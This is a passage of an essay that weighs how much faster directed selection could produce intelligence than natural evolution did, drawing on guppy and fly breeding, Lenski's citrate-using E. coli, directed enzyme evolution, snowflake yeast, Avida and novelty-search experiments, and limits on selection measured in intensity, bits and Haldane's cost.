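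Such weak selection would be undetectable in any one generation, because in a population with an effective size of 5,000, chance moves the average about a hundred times as far as selection does. Over many generations, however, the effects of steady selection add up, while random changes mostly cancel out. Roseman and Auerbach calculated that the total increase is 3.4 standard deviations beyond what chance alone would typically produce, or 2.1 if new mutations keep replenishing the variation. Selection was therefore probably involved, although the second figure is weaker evidence for it.

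### From guppies to hominins

At the guppies' rate of 1.4% per generation, brain size would grow by a factor of 3.8 in about 93 generations. That is around 2,300 years at human generation lengths, compared with the 3.19 million years the human lineage took. The guppy rate is almost 1,400 times the human lineage's average rate (3.1 orders of magnitude). It is still around 500 times the rate over Gingerich's two periods of growth alone, which lasted about 47,600 generations.

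A line probably could not keep up this pace. With 30 breeding pairs, the effective size is at most 60, so Robertson's formula limits the total gain to 120 times the first generation's. If the first generation gains 1.4%, the line needs about 180 generations instead of 93, even if the trait depends on many genes of small effect and natural selection doesn't oppose the change. New mutations could help, but nobody has selected on guppies' brains for long enough to find out.

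Other organs would also have to change. A guppy of normal length with a brain nearly four times the normal size would probably have to feed that brain with a smaller gut. Brains and bodies also share some of their genetic variation. In *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?*, Grabowski (2016) estimated this overlap from matched brain and body weights in humans, chimpanzees and other primates, and concluded that selection for larger brains alone could explain why both brains and bodies grew in the transition to *Homo erectus*. To enlarge the brain without the body, selection would also have had to favour smaller bodies. His estimate assumes that the overlap in extinct species resembled that in living ones.

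The most serious problem is that intelligence depends on more than brain volume. The guppies' larger brains did not give them a new learning strategy, and selection for volume may not produce the reorganisation that language requires. A breeder might get an animal with a human-sized brain in a few hundred generations, but it might still think like a very capable ape.

### Yudkowsky's argument from the hominin record

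Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, used this mismatch between how quickly selection can change an organ and how long the human brain took to evolve to reason about machines. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that because selection can change an organ's size quickly, the human brain should have evolved much faster if it were just an *Australopithecus* brain scaled up four times. He concluded that most of the difference between the two must lie in how the brain works, which he calls its algorithms. The guppy calculation supports his premise, since a few hundred generations might have been enough for the increase in volume.

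He next argued from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain and the saved energy would be used elsewhere in the body. Hominin brains grew instead, so he concluded that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. He also saw no sign that each improvement took much longer than the one before. From this he inferred that intelligence does not become sharply harder to improve near the human level, and that engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to improve it more easily than natural selection did.

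Yudkowsky considered the objection that selection on brains may have intensified as hominins increasingly competed by wit. In that case, steady progress could conceal rising difficulty, because evolution was putting in more effort at each stage. He replied that a mutation with advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of size *N*, and takes about

$$\frac{2 \ln N}{s}$$

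generations to do so. A 3% advantage needs 875 generations in a population of 500,000. If later improvements had brought only tiny advantages, most of them would have vanished and evolution would have stalled.

The reply limits how small the advantages for survival and reproduction could have become, but not how small the gains in thinking could have been. A slight improvement in thinking can have a large effect on reproduction if, for example, everyone prefers the cleverest available mate. Yudkowsky acknowledges this possibility but thinks it leaves little room for diminishing returns. The fossil evidence for his smooth curve is also weaker than it looks, because long pauses and bursts average out to a smooth line over millions of years.

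### Was intelligence ever under strong selection?

Lande's calculation gives only a minimum for the net push, so it doesn't show that natural selection hardly pushed intelligence at all, or that a search aimed at intelligence would gain about three orders of magnitude. Strong selection for larger brains could have alternated with strong selection against them, or the extra energy and development they require could have cancelled most of their benefit. Roseman and Auerbach favour the explanation that the best brain size shifted over time and the population followed it.

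The drawbacks of larger brains in guppies make this plausible, and so does recent human history. In *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution*, Hawks (2011) found that average brain size fell over the last 10,000 years by more than the decrease in body size would predict. He suggested that food shortages or the demands of growing a large brain had favoured smaller ones. If such demands were the main limit, heritable variation for larger brains was available all along, and a breeder who meets those demands can select on it. A computer search has no gut or birth canal to limit network size, but each test of a larger network takes more operations.

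The meaning of "selection for intelligence" is also unclear when traits develop together. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), a mathematical model produces human-sized brains even though selection acts directly only on the number of ovarian follicles, which determines fertility. Brains expand because their development is linked to that of the follicles. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) reports that this expansion requires a challenging environment and knowledge that accumulates across generations. The model shows that direct selection on brains could have been weak, but it rests on many assumptions about development and does not reproduce every pattern in the fossils.

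If the long delay came instead from waiting for rare changes in the brain's organisation, stricter selection on existing variation would have shortened it much less. Yudkowsky stresses that a mutation that helps only in combination with an earlier one has no advantage until the earlier one is common. Stronger selection makes each such mutation spread faster, but they still have to spread in order.

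Even skipping hominin evolution entirely would barely change the evolution anchor. If 100,000 hominins were alive at any time, each with a brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second, then over 3.19 million years they performed about 10^34 FLOP, a ten-millionth of Cotra's total. Nearly all of her 10^41 comes from much smaller animals, so the fruit flies are more relevant to the discount than the human fossils. Mery and Kawecki's founding flies carried enough variation for clearly better learning within 15 generations, yet natural selection had not already produced that improvement, probably because better learners fared worse when food was short. This is good evidence that evolution was not maximising learning in small animals. It doesn't show how much further a breeder could have improved their learning, since 51 generations of selection only made the flies better at an association they could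 already learn.

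## Does the speed-up hold for building new functions?

Nearly every breeding experiment so far changed something the founding animals already had, such as weight, bristles or the ability to learn an association. We can infer little from those rates about how fast selection builds multi-part functions such as sight, the other kind of "complex trait". But biologists and computer scientists have watched new abilities arise in bacteria, enzymes, yeast and computer programs, whether or not they were trying to produce them.

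### Bacteria that grow on citrate

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, each from a single cell. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each culture into fresh broth containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, then run out of glucose and starve until the next day. By November 2025 the populations had gone through 82,500 generations, according to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025). *Dynamics of Adaptation and Diversification* (Lenski and Travisano, 1995) emphasises that this is natural selection, because nobody picks out individual cells for any trait.

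The broth also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* cannot use as food when oxygen is present. Its gene *citT* makes a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but is active only without oxygen. At around 31,000 generations, after some 15 years, one population produced cells that grew weakly on citrate. By generation 33,000 their descendants grew on it well and dominated the flask, and the population had become several times larger.

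Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, divided this history into three stages. The second, in which the new ability appeared, is the easiest to explain. A DNA duplication placed one copy of *citT* next to the control region of a neighbouring gene that is active when oxygen is present. In the third stage, the cells gained extra copies of this new arrangement and grew better.

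The first stage, which they call potentiation, may explain why the ability took so long to evolve. Lenski's laboratory freezes samples of every population, so his group could revive 270 clones from different times and let them evolve again. Thirteen of the clones, all from generation 20,000 or later, produced a total of 17 citrate-using mutants. The original strain produced none, and its rate of mutation to citrate use was below 4 in 10^13 per cell per generation. Blount and colleagues concluded that earlier mutations had prepared the population. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, identified one of these mutations in the gene for citrate synthase, an enzyme central to the cell's metabolism. It seems to have spread because it helped the bacteria feed on acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose, and not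 because of any effect on citrate use.

### The same ability in a few weeks

Four years later Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, selected directly for bacteria that could use citrate. In some flasks citrate was the only food. In others they added enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth, then waited a week instead of a day before moving 1% of the culture to fresh broth. For most of that week, only cells that could use citrate could multiply.

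The experiments produced 46 independent citrate-using mutants, the fastest within about 12 generations. In the weekly transfers with as little citrate as Lenski used, 15 of 16 flasks of K-12, a common laboratory strain, evolved citrate use within nine weeks, as did 6 of 12 flasks of Lenski's own founding strain. The four sequenced mutants had extra copies of *citT*, and the strong citrate users among them also had a new control region beside it, much as in Lenski's population. A strain with *citT* deleted never gained the ability.

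The results for Lenski's own strain give a rough estimate of the speed-up. Each of his flasks grows about 5 × 10^8 cells a day, so the 12 populations together produced about 3 × 10^13 cells before the first citrate user appeared. In the weekly experiment, each flask grew about 1.6 × 10^9 cells a week. Twelve flasks over nine weeks produced 1.7 × 10^11 cells and six successes, or 3 × 10^10 cells per success. Selecting directly for citrate use cut the number of cells needed by a factor of about 1,000, and the number of generations by a factor of about 600. Lenski's experiment had only one success, so the true factor could easily be several times larger or smaller. The mutants from Lenski's strain still grew poorly on citrate, so the fair comparison is with his first weak citrate users, at around generation 31,000.

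### What the two experiments disagree about

Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the long wait was an artefact of Lenski's conditions and that no new genetic information had evolved. Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, suggested why the wait was so long. Duplications of *citT* arise often, but they are unstable and slow growth on glucose. In Lenski's flasks, each day of growth on glucose would have removed most of the duplications that the previous night's starvation had favoured. A week of starvation gives them time to spread and to acquire the rarer change that makes them useful.

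In reply, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*) inserted the rearranged *citT* into clones from different points in the history of Lenski's population and competed each one against the same clone without it to measure its effect directly.

| Clones from | Effect of active *citT* on fitness |
|---|---|
| The ancestor and early generations | +1.7% |
| About 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% |
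| 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4%, not distinguishable from zero |
| 29,000 generations onwards | +2.4% |

The first step towards citrate use was slightly beneficial from the beginning, but in the early generations many mutations improved growth on glucose by more, and cells with them crowded out any citrate users. Then other mutations in the lineage made the first step harmful for thousands of generations. By generation 29,000 it was beneficial again, and the easy improvements on glucose had run out, so its 2.4% gain was among the best still available. Leon and colleagues argue that starvation hides these effects, because a cell that can grow at all beats a cell that cannot, whatever its other mutations.

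In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) attribute the delay to the strain instead. When a cell takes in citrate, it expels succinate, a smaller molecule, which the K-12 strain can take back up. Lenski's strain has a defect that prevents this, so it needs a second mutation before it can use citrate efficiently. They put the chance of the first change at about 10^-5 and the second at about 10^-9. If neither helped until both were present, one cell in 10^14 would have them, and they say the experiment had produced about that many cells. They expect that 12 flasks of K-12 would all have gained the ability quickly. None of the other 11 populations in Lenski's experiment has gained it in the two decades since the first did.

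In their group's earlier work, half of the flasks with the defective strain produced weak citrate users within nine weeks, so the defect cannot account for the 31,000 generations that passed before the first weak ones appeared in Lenski's experiment. It may well explain why those weak users took longer to become strong.

The dispute matters less to the speed of search than it does to biologists, who are partly arguing about whether the result deserves to be called an innovation. The Scientist's report on the 2016 exchange, Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, called the argument more about semantics than science. Everyone involved accepts that the new ability reused an existing gene, and that it appeared quickly once the conditions strongly favoured the first weak version. Minnich and Hovde's numbers also show why the first step matters so much. If two mutations with chances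 *u*₁ and *u*₂ are worthless separately, the search needs about

$$\frac{1}{u_1 u_2} = \frac{1}{10^{-5} \times 10^{-9}} = 10^{14}$$

cells. If the first mutation spreads through the population by itself, the two waits add up instead of multiplying:

$$\frac{1}{u_1} + \frac{1}{u_2} \approx 10^5 + 10^9 \approx 10^9$$

Rewarding the first step saves five orders of magnitude in this example, and would save more if the function needed three or four mutations.

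The new ability also remained imperfect. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* describes how Lenski's group kept citrate-using bacteria for another 2,500 generations, some of them in broth with no other food. They adapted rapidly in some respects, but several lines seemed to become less fit and many cells died.

### Enzymes

Chemists have used directed evolution on enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, since the early 1990s. They copy an enzyme's gene with deliberate errors, put the copies into bacteria, measure how well each variant works and start the next round from the best. In 1993 Keqin Chen and Frances Arnold used several rounds of this to adapt a protein-cutting enzyme to a solvent that normally makes it work very poorly. The adapted enzyme was 256 times as efficient in the solvent as the natural one. In 1994 Willem Stemmer also recombined the best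 variants between rounds, as sexual reproduction does. After three such rounds, and two of crossing back to the original gene to remove useless mutations, bacteria carrying the enzyme survived 32,000 times as much of the antibiotic cefotaxime as bacteria with the original enzyme. Mutation without recombination raised resistance only 16-fold.

The number of variants a laboratory can test limits how many amino acids it can change in each step. An enzyme of 300 amino acids has 300 × 19 = 5,700 variants that differ from it in one position, because each amino acid can be replaced by any of 19 others, and about 16 million that differ in two. Measuring a few thousand variants per round covers a good share of the single changes but almost none of the double ones. Testing at this scale works as long as each useful change improves the enzyme on its own, but fails when two changes help only together.

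Much of the speed-up comes from the supply of mutations. Bacteria make about one copying error per 10^10 letters of DNA, so a gene of 1,000 letters changes in only one cell in ten million per generation. A chemist can put a mutation in nearly every copy of the target gene and leave the rest of the genome alone. This helps less in animals, because their genomes are larger and mutate more often as a whole. About half of a nematode's offspring already carry a new mutation, although few of these mutations fall in genes that affect any particular ability.

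Continuous methods remove the pauses between rounds. In 2011 Kevin Esvelt, Jacob Carlson and David Liu described a system that puts the gene under selection into a virus that infects bacteria. The virus can make infectious offspring only if the gene's product performs the selected function, and a steady flow of fresh bacteria washes out viruses that reproduce too slowly. One experiment completed about 200 rounds in eight days. In 2018 Arjun Ravikumar, Chang Liu and colleagues described a yeast system that copies one chosen gene with about 100,000 times the normal error rate, and ran 90 cultures side by side.

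All of these methods improve something that already works a little. Esvelt's group started two of its three experiments from abilities too weak to measure, but to evolve an enzyme that recognised a new start signal on DNA, it first rewarded the enzyme for recognising a hybrid of the old signal and the new one. The chemical company Codexis and the drug maker Merck used a similar approach to develop an enzyme for making the diabetes drug sitagliptin, in work that Christopher Savile and colleagues published in 2010. Their starting enzyme had no detectable effect on the large molecule they wanted it to convert, so they first improved it on a cut-down version of that molecule before moving to the full one. After 11 rounds, the enzyme had 27 mutations and was more than 10,000 times as active as the first variant with any measurable effect.

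Some experiments began without any existing function to improve. Computer designers at the California Institute of Technology tried to make an enzyme for a reaction that no known natural enzyme had evolved to perform. Their first design did nothing, so they studied its structure and redesigned it until it worked slightly. In 2013 Rebecca Blomberg, Donald Hilvert and colleagues reported that 17 rounds of evolution had then made the redesigned enzyme about 500 times as efficient. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak tested 6 × 10^12 proteins with random sequences for the ability to bind ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They found four unrelated families that could and estimated that about one random protein in 10^11 can bind ATP, which is a much simpler job than most enzymes perform.

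New genes inside living cells follow the same pattern. In an experiment published in 2012, Joakim Näsvall and colleagues started with a bacterial gene that already did two jobs badly, and selected for both at once until the cells had separate copies specialised for each. According to Roth and Maisnier-Patin, this produced a new gene function within 3,000 generations.

Progress also slows as enzymes improve. In 2012 Nobuhiko Tokuriki and colleagues evolved a pesticide-degrading enzyme to prefer a different kind of molecule, shifting its preference more than a billionfold over 18 rounds. The first mutations improved the enzyme more than 25 times as much as the later ones.

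| Starting point | Goal | Rounds | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic-resistance enzyme (Stemmer) | Resistance to cefotaxime | 3, plus 2 back-crosses | 32,000-fold in dose survived |
| Sitagliptin enzyme (Savile) | Converting a large molecule | 11 | More than 10,000-fold |
| Redesigned artificial enzyme (Blomberg) | A reaction new to enzymes | 17 | About 500-fold |
| Pesticide-degrading enzyme (Tokuriki) | A different target molecule | 18 | More than 10^9-fold in preference |

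These are large gains for the number of rounds, but we can't calculate a speed-up from them because nobody has let the same enzymes evolve towards the same goals without directed selection.

### Yeast that settle

A simple form of multicellular life evolves readily, although it looks like a much bigger step than a new diet. In 2012 William Ratcliff, Michael Travisano and colleagues grew ten populations of baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells, in shaken tubes. Once a day they let each tube stand for 45 minutes and moved only the bottom 1% of the liquid to fresh broth, which favored clumps, because they sink faster than single cells. Within 60 days, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations. In these clusters, daughter cells stay attached to their mothers after dividing, and a cluster reproduces when a branch breaks off.

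Ratcliff's group later traced the change to the loss of a single gene, *ACE2*, which helps daughter cells separate. So the first step needed one common kind of mutation, one that disables a gene, and selection for fast settling favored it immediately. Baker's yeast may also have had multicellular ancestors, and some biologists suspected that the experiment had only revived an old ability. The group repeated it with a single-celled alga whose ancestors had never been multicellular. Clusters evolved again, but in only one of ten populations.

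Evolving much larger clusters took longer and depended on whether the yeast used oxygen. In 2023 Ozan Bozdag, Ratcliff and colleagues reported on snowflake yeast after 600 daily rounds of selection, about 3,000 generations. Lines that lived without oxygen had evolved clusters visible to the naked eye, around 20,000 times the size of the first snowflakes and about 10,000 times as tough. Their cells had become longer, and the branches had grown around one another, so a cluster held together even when a bond broke. Lines that used oxygen stayed small because oxygen reaches only the outer cells of a cluster, so larger clusters grew more slowly.

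The experimenters selected for falling speed, not for multicellularity itself. A two-cell clump falls slightly faster than a single cell, and a larger clump falls faster still. If they had selected for organisms with tissues, they would have had nothing to measure on the first day, and 3,000 generations of selection for falling speed have not produced anything like a nerve or a gut.

### Rewarding the steps

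Experiments with computer programs can directly test how important intermediate rewards are, because the experimenter can remove them. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves, make copying errors and compete for computing time. Each population had room for 3,600 programs. The ancestor was 50 instructions long and could only copy itself.

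A program ran faster if it performed any of nine logical operations on the numbers it received. The simplest operation doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU reports the positions at which two strings of 32 binary digits agree. A program has to build it from an instruction called NAND, using NAND at least five times and coordinating it with many other instructions. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

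When all nine operations earned a reward, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When only EQU earned one, it evolved in none of 50, even though those populations tried more variants, about 21 million each against 12 million. With intermediate rewards, the search therefore took about 27 million variants for each population that evolved EQU, while more than a billion variants tried without them produced no success. Zero successes is statistically compatible with up to about three expected successes, so the intermediate rewards reduced the number of variants needed by a factor of at least 13. This is only a lower bound, and the true factor could be in the millions.

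No single step was essential to evolving EQU. The researchers ran a further 360 populations in which one or two of the simpler operations went unrewarded, and EQU still evolved in 124 of them, or 34%. In one lineage they examined closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler operations, so the final mutation built on code that had evolved for other functions.

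In the same lineage, a mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed one of the simple operations and cut the program's rate of reproduction by more than half. Only two programs ever carried this mutation. One of them had an offspring with a further mutation that produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful change, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU depended on a harmful mutation in this way. Keeping only the top fifth of each generation speeds up change in body weight, but here it would have removed the parent of the program that gained EQU.

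Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by choosing a hard function that builds on useful simpler ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly that. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the choice limits what the experiment implies about directed search, because the researchers knew which operations led to EQU and set the rewards to grow with difficulty. Someone searching for an ability that nobody understands would have to guess at the steps.

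Other Avida experiments produced complicated behaviour without such guidance. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, programs evolved a way to count their steps, which surprised the researchers, who were studying something else. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* let parasites evolve alongside the programs. A parasite attacks hosts that perform the same operation it does, so hosts benefit from finding new and harder operations, without researchers having to plan the steps.

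### Goals that mislead

A search can also have a clear, measurable goal and do worse because of it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. In the ordinary version, the networks whose robots finished closest to the exit had the most offspring. In the other version, which they call novelty search, the exit played no part. A network scored well if its robot finished somewhere that earlier robots had not. If *x* is the robot's final position and *μ*₁ to *μ*ₖ are the *k* nearest final positions of other robots, the score is

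$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

In a maze of medium difficulty, both methods worked, but the search for the exit took about 56,000 trials on average and novelty search took about 18,000. In a harder maze, where a dead end ran close to the exit, each run had up to 250,000 trials. The search for the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, novelty search in 39, and choosing parents at random in 4. Dividing all the trials by the number of successes gives more than 3 million trials per solution for the search for the exit and about 40,000 for novelty search, roughly a 75-fold difference.

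The dead end causes the failure. Robots that enter it finish near the exit and score well, while every robot on the true route must first move away from the exit and score badly. Selection therefore keeps removing the networks that start robots along the true route. Natural selection can get stuck in similar ways, and a breeder with a single measure of success gets stuck faster.

Woolley and Stanley found a similar problem with pictures in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011). They used images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly picking the ones they liked from a small selection, and could continue from other people's images. Some visitors arrived at recognisable skulls, butterflies and cars. Woolley and Stanley ran an automatic search that rewarded similarity to such images, with far more trials than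 any visitor had used, but it mostly failed to recreate them. The visitors had usually not been looking for the picture they ended up with, and its ancestors often looked nothing like it. For example, one well-known car descends from an image of an alien's face.

This evidence against aiming is weaker than it first appears. The Picbreeder targets were pictures people had already found. The automatic search had to find those particular pictures, which is much harder than finding any picture that happens to be interesting. In the maze, aiming failed because the search measured progress by the straight-line distance to the exit. Measuring the remaining distance along the corridors would have led the robots out. Novelty search also works best where there are few different things to do. A walled maze has a limited number of places where a robot can end up, so a search that keeps looking for new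 ones must eventually reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall and let robots wander off without limit, novelty search rarely succeeded either.

### When aiming helps

Directed selection builds new functions faster than undirected evolution when three conditions hold: the starting material already does a little of what people want and they can measure it, partial progress is rewarded, and the measure of progress doesn't lead to a dead end. Selection for falling speed in yeast and for growth on citrate in starving bacteria met all three. Of these cases, only the citrate one has an undirected experiment to compare against, and the speed-up there was about three orders of magnitude.

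A search for intelligence that starts from something like a worm's nervous system would meet the first condition, since worms already learn simple associations and a programmer can score how well they do it. The second requires her to know some of the steps, or to reward many different abilities and hope that they include the right ones. She can skip some steps if the changes come from a human designer or, as in some recent systems, a language model, rather than from random mutation. She cannot check the third condition in advance. Scores on a test might rise steadily for a long time and still lead to the equivalent of the dead end beside the exit. Keeping a varied population, including some members that score badly, is the obvious safeguard, but it requires extra trials.

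The usual argument for a discount is that selection for anything except intelligence was wasted computation. The Avida result complicates this argument. Animals also had to see, steer, find food and remember where they had found it, and these abilities helped them survive long before any of them could reason. If intelligence built on these abilities, as EQU built on simpler operations, then part of the selection that produced them was needed for intelligence, and a directed search would have to do that part too.

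## How much can one generation of selection achieve at most?

A breeder can choose only among the animals that are born, and the ones she keeps must produce the whole next generation. These two facts limit how far any kind of selection can move a trait in one generation. They also affect how large a population selection needs. The evolution anchor includes 10^21 animals alive at every moment, and a directed search might need far fewer.

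### Truncation selection

Truncation selection, or breeding only from individuals above a cut-off, gives the highest average score for a given number of parents, because replacing any of them with an animal from below the cut-off would lower the average. Natural selection is usually closer to what *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics* calls proportional selection, where an individual's expected number of offspring is proportional to its score, so many mediocre animals still breed.

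For a trait that follows a bell curve, the selection intensity under truncation is

$$i = \frac{\varphi(x)}{p}$$

where *p* is the fraction kept, *x* is the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean, and *φ*(*x*) is the height of the curve at that point. For the best fifth, the cut-off is 0.84 and the height there is 0.28, so *i* is 1.4.

| Fraction kept | Selection intensity | Offspring needed per pair | Response if heritability is 0.5 (standard deviations) |
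|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 40 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 200 | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 2,000 | 1.7 |

The last row requires 200 times as many offspring per pair as the first but produces a response only 2.4 times as large. This is because a bell curve's tail thins out so fast that a very strict breeder mostly rejects animals nearly as good as the ones she keeps.

She can also gain by judging her animals more accurately. The geneticists Crow and Kimura, in *Some Genetic Problems in Natural Populations*, point out that a breeder can take the performance of an animal's relatives into account, which natural selection within a population does not do. With that extra information, the response in standard deviations is

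$$R = i \, r \, h$$

where *h* is the square root of heritability and *r* is the correlation between the breeder's score and the animal's true genetic value. If she measures only the animal itself, *r* equals *h* and the formula reduces to the breeder's equation. Perfect knowledge would make *r* equal to 1. That would raise the response by about 40% for a trait with a heritability of 0.5, and threefold for one with a heritability of 0.1. Dairy farmers have gone part of the way by using DNA markers to predict which animals carry good genes. According to Barton (2022), in *The “New Synthesis”*, this doubled the rate at which milk yield was rising.

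Breeding from the best 0.1%, with perfect knowledge of each candidate's breeding value and a heritability of 0.5, would move a trait by 2.4 standard deviations in a generation. That is a rough ceiling for polygenic traits, and several times the change per generation that any of the long selection experiments sustained.

### Selection measured in bits

Selection can also be measured as information. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Keeping the better half of a litter answers one such question about each animal, and keeping one animal in 2^*n* answers *n* of them. A breeder who keeps a fraction *p* therefore supplies at most

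$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p} \text{ bits}$$

which is 2.3 bits for the best fifth and 10 bits for the best 0.1%. The true figure is lower when some of the chosen animals owe their place to luck or good feed, because their offspring don't inherit those advantages.

In a forum post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky put the limit for a mammal population at 1 bit per generation. One bit corresponds to breeding from the best half, a selection intensity of 0.8. Such estimates are loose, and a more generous limit of 5 bits corresponds to breeding from the best 1 in 32, an intensity of 2.25. If all of this selection had acted on the trait a breeder cares about, a breeder who keeps the best 0.1% would change it only 1.5 to 4 times as fast as natural selection.

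Natural selection acts on many traits at once, however. If it acted on 100 independent and equally important traits, each would get a tenth of the intensity, and the breeder would change a trait about 15 to 40 times as fast. Yudkowsky also stresses that most selection only maintains the genome. Mammals copy their DNA with about one error per hundred million letters, and selection has to remove the harmful errors to keep the genome from getting worse. A computer can copy a program without errors, so a search over programs can use all of its selection for improvement.

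### Haldane's cost

Replacing one gene variant with a better one takes deaths, or at least failures to breed, and in 1957 Haldane worked out how many. Nelson (2015), in *Haldane's Dilemma*, goes through the calculation. Suppose that a fraction *p* of a population carries the better variant, and that everyone else leaves fewer offspring by a fraction *s*. In each generation, selection removes about *s*(1 − *p*) of the population, and the better variant becomes more common by about *sp*(1 − *p*). Dividing the first by the second gives 1/*p* deaths per unit of progress, counted in multiples of the population size. The total from the starting frequency *p*₀ to 1 is

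$$C = \int_{p_0}^{1} \frac{dp}{p} = \ln\frac{1}{p_0}$$

The advantage *s* cancels out, because strong selection removes more animals per generation but takes fewer generations. In a population of 1,000 where one individual carries the new variant, the whole replacement takes about 6,900 deaths, or 6.9 times the population size.

This is the simplest case, with one copy of each gene per individual. Animals carry two, and if a single copy of the variant gives half the benefit, the cost doubles. If a single copy gives no benefit, selection can hardly act while the variant is rare, and the cost of starting from a frequency of 1 in 10,000 rises from 9.2 to about 10,000. Haldane took 30 as a typical value and supposed that a mammal species could lose 10% of each generation to this kind of selection. One replacement then takes 30 / 0.1 = 300 generations. Nelson counts at most 500,000 generations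 since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated, enough for about 1,700 replacements in each lineage.

Nelson considers this a serious limit on natural selection, but the limit depends heavily on the assumption that selection on each gene requires separate deaths. He repeats a calculation by the biologist George Williams, in which 10,000 genes are changing at once and an average individual has the worse version of 1,000 of them, each reducing its offspring by 1%. An individual with all the better versions would have to leave more than 23,000 times as many offspring as the average one, which no mammal can do. Truncation selection doesn't require any individual to have that many offspring. A breeder who keeps the best fifth needs ten offspring per pair however many genes affect the trait, and each animal she rejects removes many unfavourable variants at once.

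A breeder can also remove more of each generation. Removing 80% instead of 10% cuts Haldane's 300 generations to about 38. The figure is approximate because his formula assumes weak selection, but the eightfold gain is close to the sevenfold difference in selection intensity, which is about 0.2 when breeding from the best 90% and 1.4 when breeding from the best 20%.

Haldane's cost can be converted into bits of information. Without selection, a variant at frequency *p*₀ has a probability *p*₀ of taking over by chance. Making its success certain therefore adds log₂(1/*p*₀) bits, which is Haldane's cost divided by ln 2. *Selection As Noisy Channel* derives this relation in modern terms, but Kimura had already used it in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He assumed a cost of 0.199 per generation, or about 0.29 bits. He estimated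 that higher animals had gained around 10^8 bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago, which fits a generation time of about a year.

### Evolution with and without sex

Kimura's rate is far below what a sexual population can achieve in theory. In 2003 the physicist David MacKay compared populations that reproduce with and without sex, and *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits him with showing that recombination speeds up the gain of information. To illustrate his model, suppose a genome has 10,000 genes, each equally likely to be a good or a bad version, and fitness is the number of good ones. The average individual has 5,000 good genes, with a standard deviation of 50. The better half of the population averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, or 5,040.

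Without sex, offspring are copies of their parent apart from new mutations. After several rounds of selection, the whole population descends from the best few founders, and further progress depends on new mutations. MacKay found that such a population gains at most about 1 bit of information per generation.

Sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes, which restores most of the spread. The next generation can then gain over 30 more good genes, and so can the one after that. After ten generations of keeping the better half, the average individual has about 320 more good genes than the average founder. That is 6.5 standard deviations above the founders' mean, a level only about one founder in 25 billion would reach. Ten rounds of halving amount to 10 bits of selection per individual, enough to pick out one in 1,024, but the improvement is about 35 bits. In MacKay's model, the gain per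 generation grows with the square root of the number of genes.

MacKay's result assumes that each gene helps by the same amount regardless of the other genes. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes the opposite extreme, in which the effect of every DNA letter depends on every other. A simulated genome of 5 million letters then picks up only about 17 beneficial mutations before any single change would make it worse. Real organisms lie somewhere between these extremes. Barton notes that breeding results fit the simpler theory well even though genes interact, but he doubts that the theory holds over evolutionary timescales.

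### Why the limits differ

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general limit that explains much of the disagreement. They measure information by how much selection changes the probability of each state a population could end up in, compared with evolution by chance and mutation alone. If selection fixes *n* DNA letters exactly and leaves the rest random, for example, that is 2*n* bits, because there are four possible letters. The gain per generation obeys

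$$\Delta D \le k N C$$

where *N* is the population size and *C* is the cost of selection in bits. The factor *k* is 1 without sex, and 2 when selection acts on both parents. For truncation selection, *C* is log₂(1/*p*), the same number of bits as before. The new limit is larger by a factor of up to 2*N*.

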